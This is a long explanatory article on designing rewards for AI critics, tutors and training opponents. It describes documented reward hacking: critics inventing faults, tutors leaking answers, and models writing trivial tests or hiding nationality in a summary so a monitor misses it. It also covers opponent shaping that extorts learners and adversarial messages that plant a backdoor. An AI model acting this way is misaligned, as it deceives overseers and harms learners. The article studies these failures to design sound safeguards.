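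Equal margins carry over well to critics if the designer rewards every correct verdict equally. A critic that earns a point for reporting a real fault but nothing for recognising sound work has an incentive to report faults, like the garage that makes more on major repairs. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic chose whether to criticise or support another model's solution and was rewarded when its choice matched the truth. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 40 percent chance that some code has a bug. If it is rewarded only for finding bugs, its best strategy is to report one, because it loses nothing if it is wrong, but if every correct verdict earns the same reward, it does better to call the code sound.

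Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that a seller with nothing to gain from lying will be honest. A training algorithm does not break ties in favour of honesty, so a critic that receives the same reward for honest and invented criticisms may drift towards either. The designer therefore has to reward honesty strictly more, which requires a way to check whether the critic's verdict was right.

In another experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic was rewarded when it convinced a language-model judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its mind. A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee that the criticisms are real, as the proof verifier's loophole shows, so the designer still needs to check the specific faults the critic reports.

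Liability is the hardest to transfer. Nobody can sue a critic, but a designer can take points back when a fault returns or a criticism proves false. In the ledger, a tutor that repairs 2 misconceptions so badly that they come back every week would lose those points each time and gain nothing extra. However, the designer has to wait for the fault to return, and training algorithms need a reward soon after the action. The wait is shorter with an AI learner, which the designer can run through many later tasks in an afternoon. With a pupil, it may take weeks, and an honest tutor would also lose points when the pupil simply forgot.

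Verifiability applies to critics in almost the same way. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the familiar advice to ask a mechanic for the part he replaced. A critic can do the equivalent by quoting the passage it objects to and explaining what is wrong with it, as McAleese and colleagues' critics do. The quotation makes it easier to check whether a fault is invented, but it doesn't show who introduced a real one.

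None of these remedies was designed for a seller who causes the fault. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, chance decides how badly the car has broken down before the mechanic sees it, so the model doesn't cover a mechanic who damages the car. According to Polizia di Stato's *Ragusa*, the Sicilian squad was caught after staff who kept the call-out records noticed that its members had gone out three times as often as the other squads. The police then put GPS trackers on the members' vehicles and found the squad leader's car at the scene of fires a few minutes before the calls came in.

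A designer could make the same comparison between tutors with similar pupils, and a tutor who made 32 corrections would stand out beside one who made 5. The comparison works only while some tutors are honest. If the designer trains every tutor on the same reward, they may all learn to plant misconceptions, in which case 32 corrections will look normal.

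## Paying for the learner's progress

A designer could reward the opponent for the learner's improvement. The opponent's reward would be the change in the learner's skill from one test to the next, so it would be negative whenever skill fell.

The pupil in the correction ledger starts with 5 misconceptions about fractions. If skill is measured as minus the number of misconceptions, the honest tutor raises it from −5 to 0 and earns 5 points. The tutor that plants 3 misconceptions in each later lesson loses 3 points for planting them and gets 3 back for removing them, so it also finishes with 5 points, instead of the 32 it earned when rewarded for corrections.

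The same thing happens with any sequence of tests. If K₀ is the learner's skill at the first test and Kₙ is the skill at the last, the total reward is

(K₁ − K₀) + (K₂ − K₁) + … + (Kₙ − Kₙ₋₁) = Kₙ − K₀

Every level between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a *telescoping sum*. Causing a fault and then curing it returns the learner to the same level, so it earns nothing.

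The cancellation fails if the designer waives the losses, perhaps because it seems harsh to penalise a tutor for a pupil's bad week. A tutor that loses nothing when skill falls can again profit from planting weaknesses and then curing them. The cancellation also fails if there are gaps between the measured periods. Suppose the pupil takes a test at the start and end of each lesson, and only changes within lessons count. The tutor could then set confusing homework and earn points for clearing up the confusion at the next lesson.

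### Potential-based rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers had this problem in the 1990s, when they gave programs extra rewards to guide them towards a goal, a practice called *reward shaping*. In one experiment, a program learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for progress towards its destination. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that don't come from a *potential*. A potential gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the destination, and the extra reward is the change in that number. The cyclist then loses as much by riding away as it gains by riding back. They proved that adding a reward of this kind never changes which strategy is best, and that, apart from simple rescaling, no other change to the reward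 is guaranteed to preserve the best strategy unless the designer knows more about the task.

The learner's skill can serve as a potential, but a count of corrections can't be derived from one. The count goes up when the learner improves but doesn't go down when the learner gets worse.

Shaping adds to a main reward, though, whereas here the change in skill is the whole reward. This matters when later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the shaping formula for this case as γ × (next potential) − (current potential), which totals γⁿ × (last potential) − (first potential) over n steps. In an endless course the first term shrinks to zero, leaving only the first potential, which teaching can't change, so a tutor with no other reward would have no reason to teach.

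Rewarding plain changes in skill avoids this. If the discount factor γ is 0.95 per lesson, a tutor who plants 3 misconceptions and removes them one lesson later loses 3 − 0.95 × 3 = 0.15 points. A tutor who removes 3 misconceptions and lets them return one lesson later gains 0.15 points, which seems fair because the pupil was better for that lesson.

### Rewarding change in either direction

Some teaching programs look for change of any kind, including forgetting. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, trained simulated robots to walk along tracks full of stumps. A teacher program chose how high the stumps were and how far apart. After each attempt, it found the most similar track the robot had tried before and calculated the *absolute learning progress*,

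|new score − old score|

It then favoured the kinds of track where this number was large, and picked one track in five at random.

Portelas and colleagues used the absolute value because a network that learns something new can lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A teacher that looks only for gains would not prioritize a skill that is getting worse. With the absolute value, a sharp fall in a skill also leads the teacher to give the robot more practice at it.

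With this method, robots with short legs, for which most tracks were impossible, mastered 14.9 percent of the test tracks, significantly more than robots trained on random tracks. A curriculum designed by hand, using knowledge of where the easy tracks were, reached more than 20 percent.

Portelas and colleagues also object to choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty, as solve-rate rewards do, because a learner can stay at that level without improving. But absolute progress can also reward a learner that isn't improving. In the earlier example of two doors with a prize of 10 behind one of them, a learner that guesses gets different results on two attempts half the time. The absolute difference between its results therefore averages 5 even though it has learned nothing, while the ordinary difference averages zero.

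Absolute progress would be a bad reward for the dishonest tutor, which would earn 3 points for planting misconceptions and 3 more for removing them. If a test followed each step, the tutor's total would be 5 + 9 × 6 = 59. Portelas and colleagues' teacher can't exploit the reward as easily, because it only chooses tracks and doesn't plan ahead. A designer could use the absolute change to decide what the learner should practise again, and the ordinary change to reward the tutor.

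### Faking net progress

The telescoping sum uses measured skill, which may differ from true skill. If each test result is the true level plus some error, the total reward is

(last true level − first true level) + (last error − first error)

Errors in the tests between them cancel, so a dishonest tutor only has to distort the first test or the last.

Suppose a pupil knows 60 of the 100 topics in a course, and an honest tutor has time to teach 10 more. The table compares this tutor with three others, using invented numbers.

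| Tutor | First test | Last test | Reward | True level a month later | Lasting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 70 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Depresses the first test | 45 | 70 | 25 | 70 | 10 |
| Teaches the tested topics first | 60 | 100 | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| Crams just before the last test | 60 | 80 | 20 | 65 | 5 |

The tutor could lower the first test score by holding the test at the end of a long lesson or unsettling the pupil beforehand. A pupil who likes the tutor might even do badly on purpose. The tutor could get a similar benefit without influencing anyone by choosing pupils whose last result was unusually bad, since they are likely to do better next time.

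The next tutor has seen the test, which covers 20 topics. The pupil already knows 12 of them, so the tutor teaches the other 8, plus 2 that aren't on the test. The pupil learns 10 topics, as with the honest tutor, but the score rises by 40 points.

The cramming tutor rushes through 20 topics and tests the pupil before the pupil forgets 15 of them. It earns twice as much as the honest tutor but produces half the lasting benefit. A later test would reveal the forgetting, but it would also delay the tutor's reward.

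### Training a copy and testing it

A designer can measure an AI learner's progress directly by training a copy of it. Zhao and colleagues named expected improvement as their ideal reward but used the failure rate because it took less computation. SOAR, the system in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026), measures the improvement directly.

They started with a small language model and competition maths problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. One copy of the model, the teacher, writes batches of 64 questions with answers. Another copy, the student, trains briefly on a batch and then attempts a sample of the hard problems. The teacher's reward is

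accuracy after training − accuracy before training

averaged over several parallel runs to reduce noise. The system then discards the trained student and restores the earlier one. When recent rewards average more than one percentage point, it keeps the best trained student, and later batches have to improve on that one.

This procedure closes several of the loopholes. The teacher can't lower the student's score on the first test, because every batch starts from the same saved student. A batch that damages the student gives the teacher a negative reward, and the damage disappears when that copy of the student is discarded. The teacher also never sees the hard problems, so it can't copy them.

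The researchers trained new students with the teacher's questions and tested them on hard problems held back from training. Students trained on hard problems alone solved 9.6 percent of the held-back problems from one collection at least once in 32 tries. Adding the teacher's best questions raised this by 9.3 points, while quadrupling the attempts per problem in ordinary training raised it by only 2.8 points. The questions also helped with a third collection that was never used in the teacher's reward.

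Sundaram and colleagues compared this teacher with three that were rewarded for questions of moderate difficulty. One of the three produced students who made little or no progress. The other two did better, but the questions had become repetitive. On a measure of how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains, the moderate-difficulty teachers scored about 11, the progress-rewarded teachers 32 to 35, and the untrained model 35.

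Surprisingly, another language model judged only 32.8 percent of the answers to the useful questions fully correct, and 63 percent of the questions well posed. One question asked for "the value of x" in a formula that didn't determine it. A validity gate that required correct answers would have thrown away about two thirds of the questions. Questions with wrong answers may help only students that are completely stuck, which can benefit from practising the right kind of problem even when the marking is poor.

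Calculating each reward takes a lot of compute because it requires training several students. The reward is also coarse, because one extra correct answer out of 64 raises a student's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The experiments used a single model with 3 billion parameters, and a larger one would need more compute.

### Estimating progress without training

*CompassPlay* (2026) presents a method that uses less compute, estimating how much a problem would help without training on it. The estimate uses *gradients*. A gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number describes how the model's error on a problem would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient to reduce the error.

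Let g be the gradient for a new problem and h the average gradient for some reference problems, which represent what the designer wants the model to learn. After a small training step of size η on the new problem,

fall in reference error ≈ η × (g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + …)

The sum is large when the two gradients point the same way, but it can also be large because g is long. CompassPlay therefore divides the sum by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a model has only two parameters and h is (3, 4). A problem with gradient (6, 8) has a sum of 50 and a cosine of 1, because it points in the same direction as h. A problem with gradient (20, 0) has a larger sum, 60, but its cosine is only 0.6 because it points in a different direction.

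The researchers tested this in Zhao and colleagues' system, where a single model proposes and solves Python problems. The proposer received a fixed penalty for problems the solver always or never solved. For all other problems, its reward was the cosine instead of the failure rate. The reference was a set of 32 maths problems that the proposer never saw.

| | Failure-rate reward | CompassPlay | Difference |
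|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on coding tests | 56.9% | 58.4% | 1.5 points |
| Average score on maths tests | 47.7% | 50.4% | 2.7 points |

These are averages over three runs. The coding result is fairly consistent, but CompassPlay's maths scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs, which is larger than the gain. CompassPlay also used about a third more computing time. When each method had the same processor time, they were almost level after 60 hours, and CompassPlay was ahead by about 1 point in coding and 0.7 in maths after 69 hours.

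*CompassPlay* also reports better results than SOAR, using less compute. But the researchers had to rebuild SOAR, changed it in five ways and ran it once. Their version finished with a lower coding score than the untrained model, so the comparison probably wasn't a fair test of the original.

The method went wrong when the proposer could see the reference. In the theorem-proving version, the proposer starts from a theorem the solver has already proved, and that proof supplies the reference gradient. The easiest way to match the gradient is to write the same theorem again. By round 75, 96 percent of the eligible problems were near-copies. In an earlier round, 77.5 percent were identical to the original except for names and spacing. With the failure-rate reward, fewer than 1 percent were near-copies by round 40.

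The copies passed the validity checks because they were true and provable. They also met the solve-rate condition because the solver sometimes failed to prove them again.

The researchers fixed this by multiplying the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J, where J is the share of the two theorems' combined vocabulary that appears in both. An exact copy has a J of 1 and receives no reward. Near-copies then stayed below 0.5 percent in rounds 60 to 150. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 under the failure-rate reward. It had matched that 2,010 total by round 93, using 40 percent less processor time.

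The theorem-proving results come from one run per method, so a difference of 21 theorems could be chance. The copying is much harder to explain by chance. The version that copied was slightly ahead of the version with the failure-rate reward for much of training, so a designer who watched only the solver's results might not have noticed anything wrong.

### Tutors that leak the answer

Several researchers have trained language-model tutors on whether a student gets the right answer afterwards. The student is usually another language model, because training takes far more conversations than people could provide. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had a tutor discuss a maths problem with a simulated student, then asked the student to solve that same problem several times. The tutor's reward was

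solve rate after the conversation − λ, if a judge objects to the teaching

and the solve rate alone if no judge objects. The judges were language models that looked for leaked answers and unhelpful teaching.

| Tutor's reward | Rise in student's solve rate | Conversations that leak the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Solve rate, no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
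| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Judges' verdict only | 7.6 points | 3.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer. The student's parameters don't change during the conversation, so its improvement comes from having the conversation in its context during the test. A student that copied the answer from the tutor's last message would score full marks without getting better at maths.

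The size of the penalty, λ, determines when leaking is worthwhile. If a leaked answer always leads to a correct solution and the judges always notice, the reward for leaking is 1 − λ. With a penalty of 0.75, the reward is 0.25, which is still more than the tutor would get from honest tutoring on problems that the student would then solve less than a quarter of the time. A penalty above 1 removes this incentive, as long as the judges catch every leak. Testing the student on a different problem that needs the same method would be better, since the leaked answer wouldn't help.

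Rewarding the next step can be just as easy to exploit. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 studies, describes a tutor trained partly on the predicted chance that the student's next response would be correct. Such a tutor could raise that chance by asking an easier question. According to the survey, frequent rewards are easier for the tutor to learn from but also easier to game, while rewards based on later results are noisier but closer to real learning.

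### Simulated and real students

A tutor trained on simulated students may learn to help only those students. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones in about 2,000 online maths lessons. At each turn, a language model read the lesson so far and wrote what the student might say next. When the real student made an error, a model with simple instructions adapted from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' prompt made the same error only 2.2 percent of the time. Training on real lessons raised this to 8.2 percent at best.

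A tutor that has to find and correct misconceptions needs practice with ones people really have. Reproducing a particular person's mistake is a demanding test, though, and a simulator could be useful without passing it. Scarlatos and colleagues also warn that a simulator trained to score well on their measures may learn to exploit errors in them, so they recommend checking with human experts.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators of chess players on the games of real players. The simulators predicted a player's next move 51 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a version of Maia and 23 percent for GPT-5.4, a general language model. They then trained a tutor to explain what was wrong with a real player's bad move. A simulated player reads the explanation and chooses again, and the tutor's reward depends on how much better the new move is according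 to Stockfish.

Strong players rated the resulting tutors. The table gives the share of explanations that contained no misleading factual error.

| Simulated player used for the reward | Explanations without a misleading error |
|---|---|
| None (tutor before this training) | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.6% |
| StudentSim | 90.5% |

Training with GPT-5.4 as the student seems to have made the tutor slightly less accurate. The student could find a better move even after a faulty explanation, and the tutor would still get the credit. StudentSim's reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for teaching style, so its advantage isn't due only to better simulation.

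Yang and colleagues' simulator may also be too easy to teach. After reading advice, it switched to the recommended move 91 percent of the time. The researchers treat a high rate as good, but a language model wrote the chess advice in their training data and the players never read it, so nobody knows how often they would have followed it. The raters judged the explanations, not whether anyone played better later. The researchers leave learning and forgetting over time to future work.

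Results with people are scarcer. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task, and there is even less evidence on whether learning lasts. One exception was a five-month trial in high schools, in which a program chose the order of practice problems based on how students were doing. These students did better on a final exam, taken without help, than students who got the problems in a fixed order.

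### A separate examiner

Such an exam suggests a better way to reward a tutor. A separate examiner would test the learner before the tutor has any contact with them, and again some time after the course, on a date the tutor doesn't know. The examiner would draw new questions each time from a large collection that the tutor never sees. The tutor then couldn't lower the learner's first score, teach only the tested topics or choose when the last test takes place.

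Like an examiner who lists a pupil's misconceptions, the examiner who tests the learner's progress shouldn't have a reward that depends on the results. The learner should take the tests without the tutor's help. If the learner is a language model, this means testing it in a new conversation that contains nothing the tutor wrote.

A fair test of one pupil is still very noisy. Suppose a pupil's true level rises from 60 to 70 percent and each test has 40 independent questions. The standard error of the measured gain is

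√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points, slightly more than the gain itself. The designer could average the results of 100 pupils, which reduces the error to about 1 point, but the tutor would then get one reward for a hundred courses. An AI learner can answer 4,000 questions in each test and achieve the same precision alone.

A tutor that never sees the test questions can still learn from thousands of rewards which topics raise the score. SOAR's teacher gradually moved from word problems to algebra and calculus in this way. That was useful because the hard problems represented what the designers wanted, but the same process would lead a tutor to neglect any topic left out of the test. The designer therefore needs another test that covers more topics and never affects the tutor's reward.

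## Opponents that profit from keeping the learner weak

A chess sparring program that earns a point for each error the trainee makes stops earning points from knight forks once the trainee stops missing them. If its reward covers a whole course, every weakness the trainee fixes reduces the points it can earn later. A reward that covers only one session doesn't include those later losses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program can present forks in two ways. It can make the pattern plain by setting 12 forks per session that all look alike. At the usual error rate of 40 percent, the trainee misses 4.8 of them in the first session, then learns enough to halve the number each time. Over ten sessions the program collects

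4.8 + 2.4 + 1.2 + … ≈ 9.6 errors

The opponent can also disguise the pattern by setting fewer forks and surrounding each with other threats, so that the trainee blames each lost piece on something different. The trainee then makes only 3 errors per session but learns nothing, so the total over ten sessions is 30.

The opponent causes more errors by disguising the forks than by making them plain, unless the course lasts only one or two sessions. Over ten sessions, it causes the most errors, 31.8, by disguising the forks in the first nine and making them plain in the last. In an endless course, disguising the forks gives the opponent a higher reward if the training algorithm weights each session at more than about 55 percent of the one before.

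None of the 30 errors is a manufactured mistake. The trainee had the weakness already, could have found the right move, and would miss the same forks against a neutral opponent. The program hasn't lied either. The harm is that the trainee doesn't learn. The designer can't detect this from a list of errors and would need to know how fast similar trainees improve with another teacher.

The maze-builders and problem-setters described earlier mostly have no incentive to keep the learner weak, because they earn a separate reward for each maze or problem. The incentive appears when a designer rewards an opponent for results across many of the learner's updates, perhaps hoping that the opponent will plan a curriculum.

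### Anticipating the learner's next update

*Opponent shaping* is the study of agents that take into account how other agents learn and try to influence that learning. In that literature, the influencing agent is the *shaper*, and the "opponent" is the agent it tries to influence, which here is the learner.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA and tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

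A *naive learner* adjusts its probabilities as if the other player's strategy were fixed. Two naive learners usually end up defecting, with an average score of −1.98. LOLA looks one update ahead and tries to increase

own return now + (learner's next change of strategy) × (effect of that change on own return)

When a strategy has several parameters, the second term is a sum of such products. LOLA can influence this term because the learner's next update depends on how LOLA plays. For example, if LOLA punishes defection, the learner's next update moves it towards cooperation, which raises LOLA's later score.

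Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 against each other, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Against a naive learner, LOLA scored −1.28 and the learner −1.54. The learner did worse than LOLA but better than it would have done against another naive learner, so being shaped isn't always bad for a learner.

LOLA has two serious limits: it needs the learner's parameters or an estimate of them, and it looks only one update ahead. *COLA* (2022) also calls its behaviour "arrogant", because a LOLA agent assumes it can shape others without having to adapt to their shaping.

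### Learning to extort

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed both limits with a method called M-FOS. The shaper chooses a strategy for a whole episode of the game, the learner updates, and the shaper chooses again. In the simplest games this continues for 100 updates. Training increases the shaper's total score across all the episodes, with each episode weighted at 99 percent of the one before. The shaper doesn't need to know the learner's update rule, because it discovers by trial and error which strategies lead to higher scores later.

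The table compares the scores of M-FOS and a naive learner with those of two naive learners playing each other. Scores from different games aren't comparable.

| Game | M-FOS | Learner facing M-FOS | Learner facing another learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.98 |
| Matching pennies | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Chicken | 0.97 | −1.03 | 0 |
| Coin game | 44.26 | −24.62 | 4.25 |

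In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting, so learning from this opponent left it worse off than a player that never learned. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between plain defection and a strategy close to extortion. The learner kept changing its play back and forth without catching up.

Extortion here means forcing a fixed relationship between the two players' scores that favours the extorter, while the other player still does best by cooperating. William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in 2012 that this is possible. M-FOS came close to this strategy against a learner that always found the best reply to the shaper's next move. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers hadn't expected such strategies to emerge.

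Matching pennies is the closest of these games to the disguised forks. Each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, while the other wins if they differ. A player that chooses each side half the time has no weakness to exploit. Against a naive learner, LOLA gradually settled on that strategy to avoid being exploited, and both scores went to about zero. M-FOS instead kept steering the learner back to strategies that M-FOS could exploit, so although the learner was learning throughout, each update created another weakness.

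In Chicken, both players suffer badly if neither swerves. M-FOS did poorly there against LOLA, which committed itself to driving straight after a single update. M-FOS won when the researchers also let it choose its opening strategy.

The coin game is harder because the players move around a grid. A player earns a point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. M-FOS had access to the learner's strategy in the three simpler games, but here it had only the learner's past actions. It still made the learner more likely to collect coins of its own colour and leave the rest.

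These shapers earned reward for their own scores in games where one player can gain at the other's expense. A sparring program that earns points for a chess trainee's errors over a long course is in a similar position, but the trainee is much harder to model than a player described by five probabilities, and will probably notice some of what the program is doing.

### Messages that interfere with learning

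A shaper doesn't have to play the game. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) studied an adversary that could only attach a message to what an AI learner observed. It couldn't hide anything from the learner, change the task or its rewards, or see what the learner did. It always sent the same message in the same situation throughout a learner's training.

The researchers trained many learners from scratch alongside each candidate adversary, scored the adversary by how badly the learners did during training, and then adjusted it. For one simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, this took more than 8 million learners but only two hours of computing.

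In all four test tasks, learners did much worse with the adversary than with random messages or a string of zeros. When the researchers trained an ally with the opposite goal, its messages helped learners learn faster.

The harm occurs because a neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so a change that helps in one can hurt in another. In the pole-balancing task, the adversary's messages made updates from early in an attempt interfere with later ones. Lu and colleagues proved that a learner with a separate table entry for every situation is immune, provided that it starts with no preference between messages, because what it learns in one situation doesn't affect any other.

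Selecting environments for high regret can teach a learner the wrong probabilities by changing which events it encounters. Here the events followed the same rules as before, but irrelevant information presented with them harmed the learner.

The adversary could also leave a back door. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to reach for a blue circle while the adversary's messages built up associations in the arm's network. After training, a second set of messages steered the arm to a yellow circle instead, almost as accurately as a program that controlled the arm directly. A final test without messages might not reveal the back door.

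Lu and colleagues compared their adversary with one that updated alongside the learner. Unlike theirs, the second adversary could vary its messages at random, change them during training and practise against the learner's current strategy. But it didn't take the learner's long-term development into account, and the learner eventually learned to ignore its messages. Lu and colleagues' adversary, which did take that development into account, did more harm despite being more restricted.

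### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model could shape another. Both were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, and made each move by writing a single letter. The learner updated after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after five games and saw a running count of past outcomes.

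The table gives average payoffs per round after training. These games use a different scale from the earlier ones, and mutual defection is now worth 1.

| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

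In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply at first, held it steady to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it to almost nothing. It encouraged learners that started out less cooperative for longer before exploiting them. Giving an ordinary learner a running summary of the game wasn't enough to produce these results.

In the stag hunt, both players get the highest reward when they hunt a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. Ordinary pairs settled on hares in 90 percent of runs, while the shaper always led its partner to hunt the stag. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's reward in the prisoner's dilemma so that it was highest when both players cooperated. The learner's average reward then rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

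Designers could try to make a shaper benevolent by rewarding it for the players' combined payoff. When Garcia Segura and colleagues considered this, the equilibrium moved to an outcome in which the shaper cooperated and the learner defected. A sparring program rewarded this way might learn to let the trainee win.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adapts another method, Advantage Alignment, to language models. According to the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), this method adds a term to the usual measure of how good an action is:

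(how much better than expected the agent's earlier moves turned out) × (how good this move is for the other player)

The term favours moves that help the other player if the agent has done well so far, and moves that hurt the other player if the agent has done badly. The resulting language-model agents pursue their own goals but punish greedy players.

These experiments use short games with a few fixed moves, and Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models are harder to shape. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that they are. In a game between a hider and a seeker, language models faced an opponent that models another agent's learning. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version did worse in both roles, at −13.0 and −16.1. These scores measure how well the models play,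 though, and a model that plays badly against a shaper may still be hard to retrain.

### Rewarding one session at a time

If an opponent preserves weaknesses because it can exploit them for reward later, the designer can stop counting later rewards. When only one session counts, the chess program is rewarded for 4.8 errors if it makes the forks plain and 3 if it disguises them, so it makes them plain. The trainee's improvement doesn't reduce the program's reward in that session.

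But this depends on the numbers. If disguised forks caused 5 errors per session, even a program rewarded only for the current session would disguise them. A short horizon removes the gain from preserving a weakness but doesn't reward teaching, so the designer has to judge longer-term effects separately.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a general method of this kind at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning increases

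reward for this step + rewards for all later steps

whereas MONA increases

reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens. For the chess program, a step could be one session. The designer would read the record and add points if the forks were easy to learn from.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which an agent could cheat by setting up an advantage in one step and benefiting from it in a later one.

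In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A judge rewarded correct tests but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, some with the same answer every time, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA and the same feedback, the model got a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which may have affected how it learned.

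In the second, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

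The third was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both in, while an agent with a horizon of one step didn't. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they still found one at which it did so without cheating.

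The overseer's approval must not depend on results. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the approval the summary-writer received depended on whether that decision was right. The writer again learned to hide nationality in the summary, this time so the frozen copy could use it.

That makes MONA awkward to combine with a delayed examination of the learner. An exam result is an outcome, so a tutor rewarded for it may find ways to raise the score that the designer wouldn't approve of. MONA avoids this risk but relies on the designer to recognise a good lesson. The choice between them depends on whether the designer trusts the exam more than their own judgement of a lesson.

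MONA also reduces performance, because it gives an agent no incentive to find good strategies that its overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A sparring program might discover a strange order of exercises that teaches forks twice as fast, but it would not be rewarded unless the designer could see why the order worked. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

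### When the learner leaves

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that is rewarded within a single step, such as taunts that cause errors in the same session. A short horizon makes this worse, because an opponent whose trainee quits in disgust loses only future rewards, which fall outside the horizon. The table combines the fork example with the earlier calculation of how often trainees return.

| Sessions covered by the reward | Does disguising forks pay? | Does taunting pay? |
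|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 to 17 | Yes | Yes |
| 18 or more | Yes | No |

With these invented numbers, no horizon removes both incentives. Weighting later sessions less doesn't remove both either, because the opponent gains from disguising unless each session counts for less than 55 percent of the one before, and gains from taunting unless each counts for more than about 94 percent.

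The designer can keep the one-session horizon and use approval to discourage taunts. Taunting adds 5 errors to a session, so if the designer always notices, a deduction of more than 5 points makes it unprofitable. If the designer notices only half the time, the deduction has to exceed 10 points.

Approval works less well when the designer doesn't foresee what will drive a trainee away. Twelve near-identical forks in a row may teach the pattern quickly but bore the trainee into quitting. Adding points for each trainee who returns would lengthen the program's horizon again. Instead, the designer could study which sessions made earlier trainees leave and mark down new sessions that resemble them. A session's reward would then not depend on whether its own trainee came back.

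## Using causal diagrams to find incentives to manipulate

So far, finding loopholes in a reward has meant taking one reward at a time and asking what else would raise it. A designer can do part of this more systematically by drawing a diagram of what the opponent can affect, what those things affect in turn, and what determines the reward. Each path in the diagram from the opponent's action to its reward is a possible way to earn that reward.

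The drawing is a *causal influence diagram*. It consists of points, called nodes, and arrows between them.

- A *decision node* is a choice the agent makes, such as a sparring program's next move.
- A *utility node* is a quantity the agent tries to make as large as possible, such as its reward.
- A *chance node* is anything else that matters, such as the trainee's mood.

An arrow means that the variable at its tail directly affects the variable at its head. If somebody stepped in and changed the first, the second could change too, but not the other way round. The arrows can't form a loop. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the tail when it chooses.

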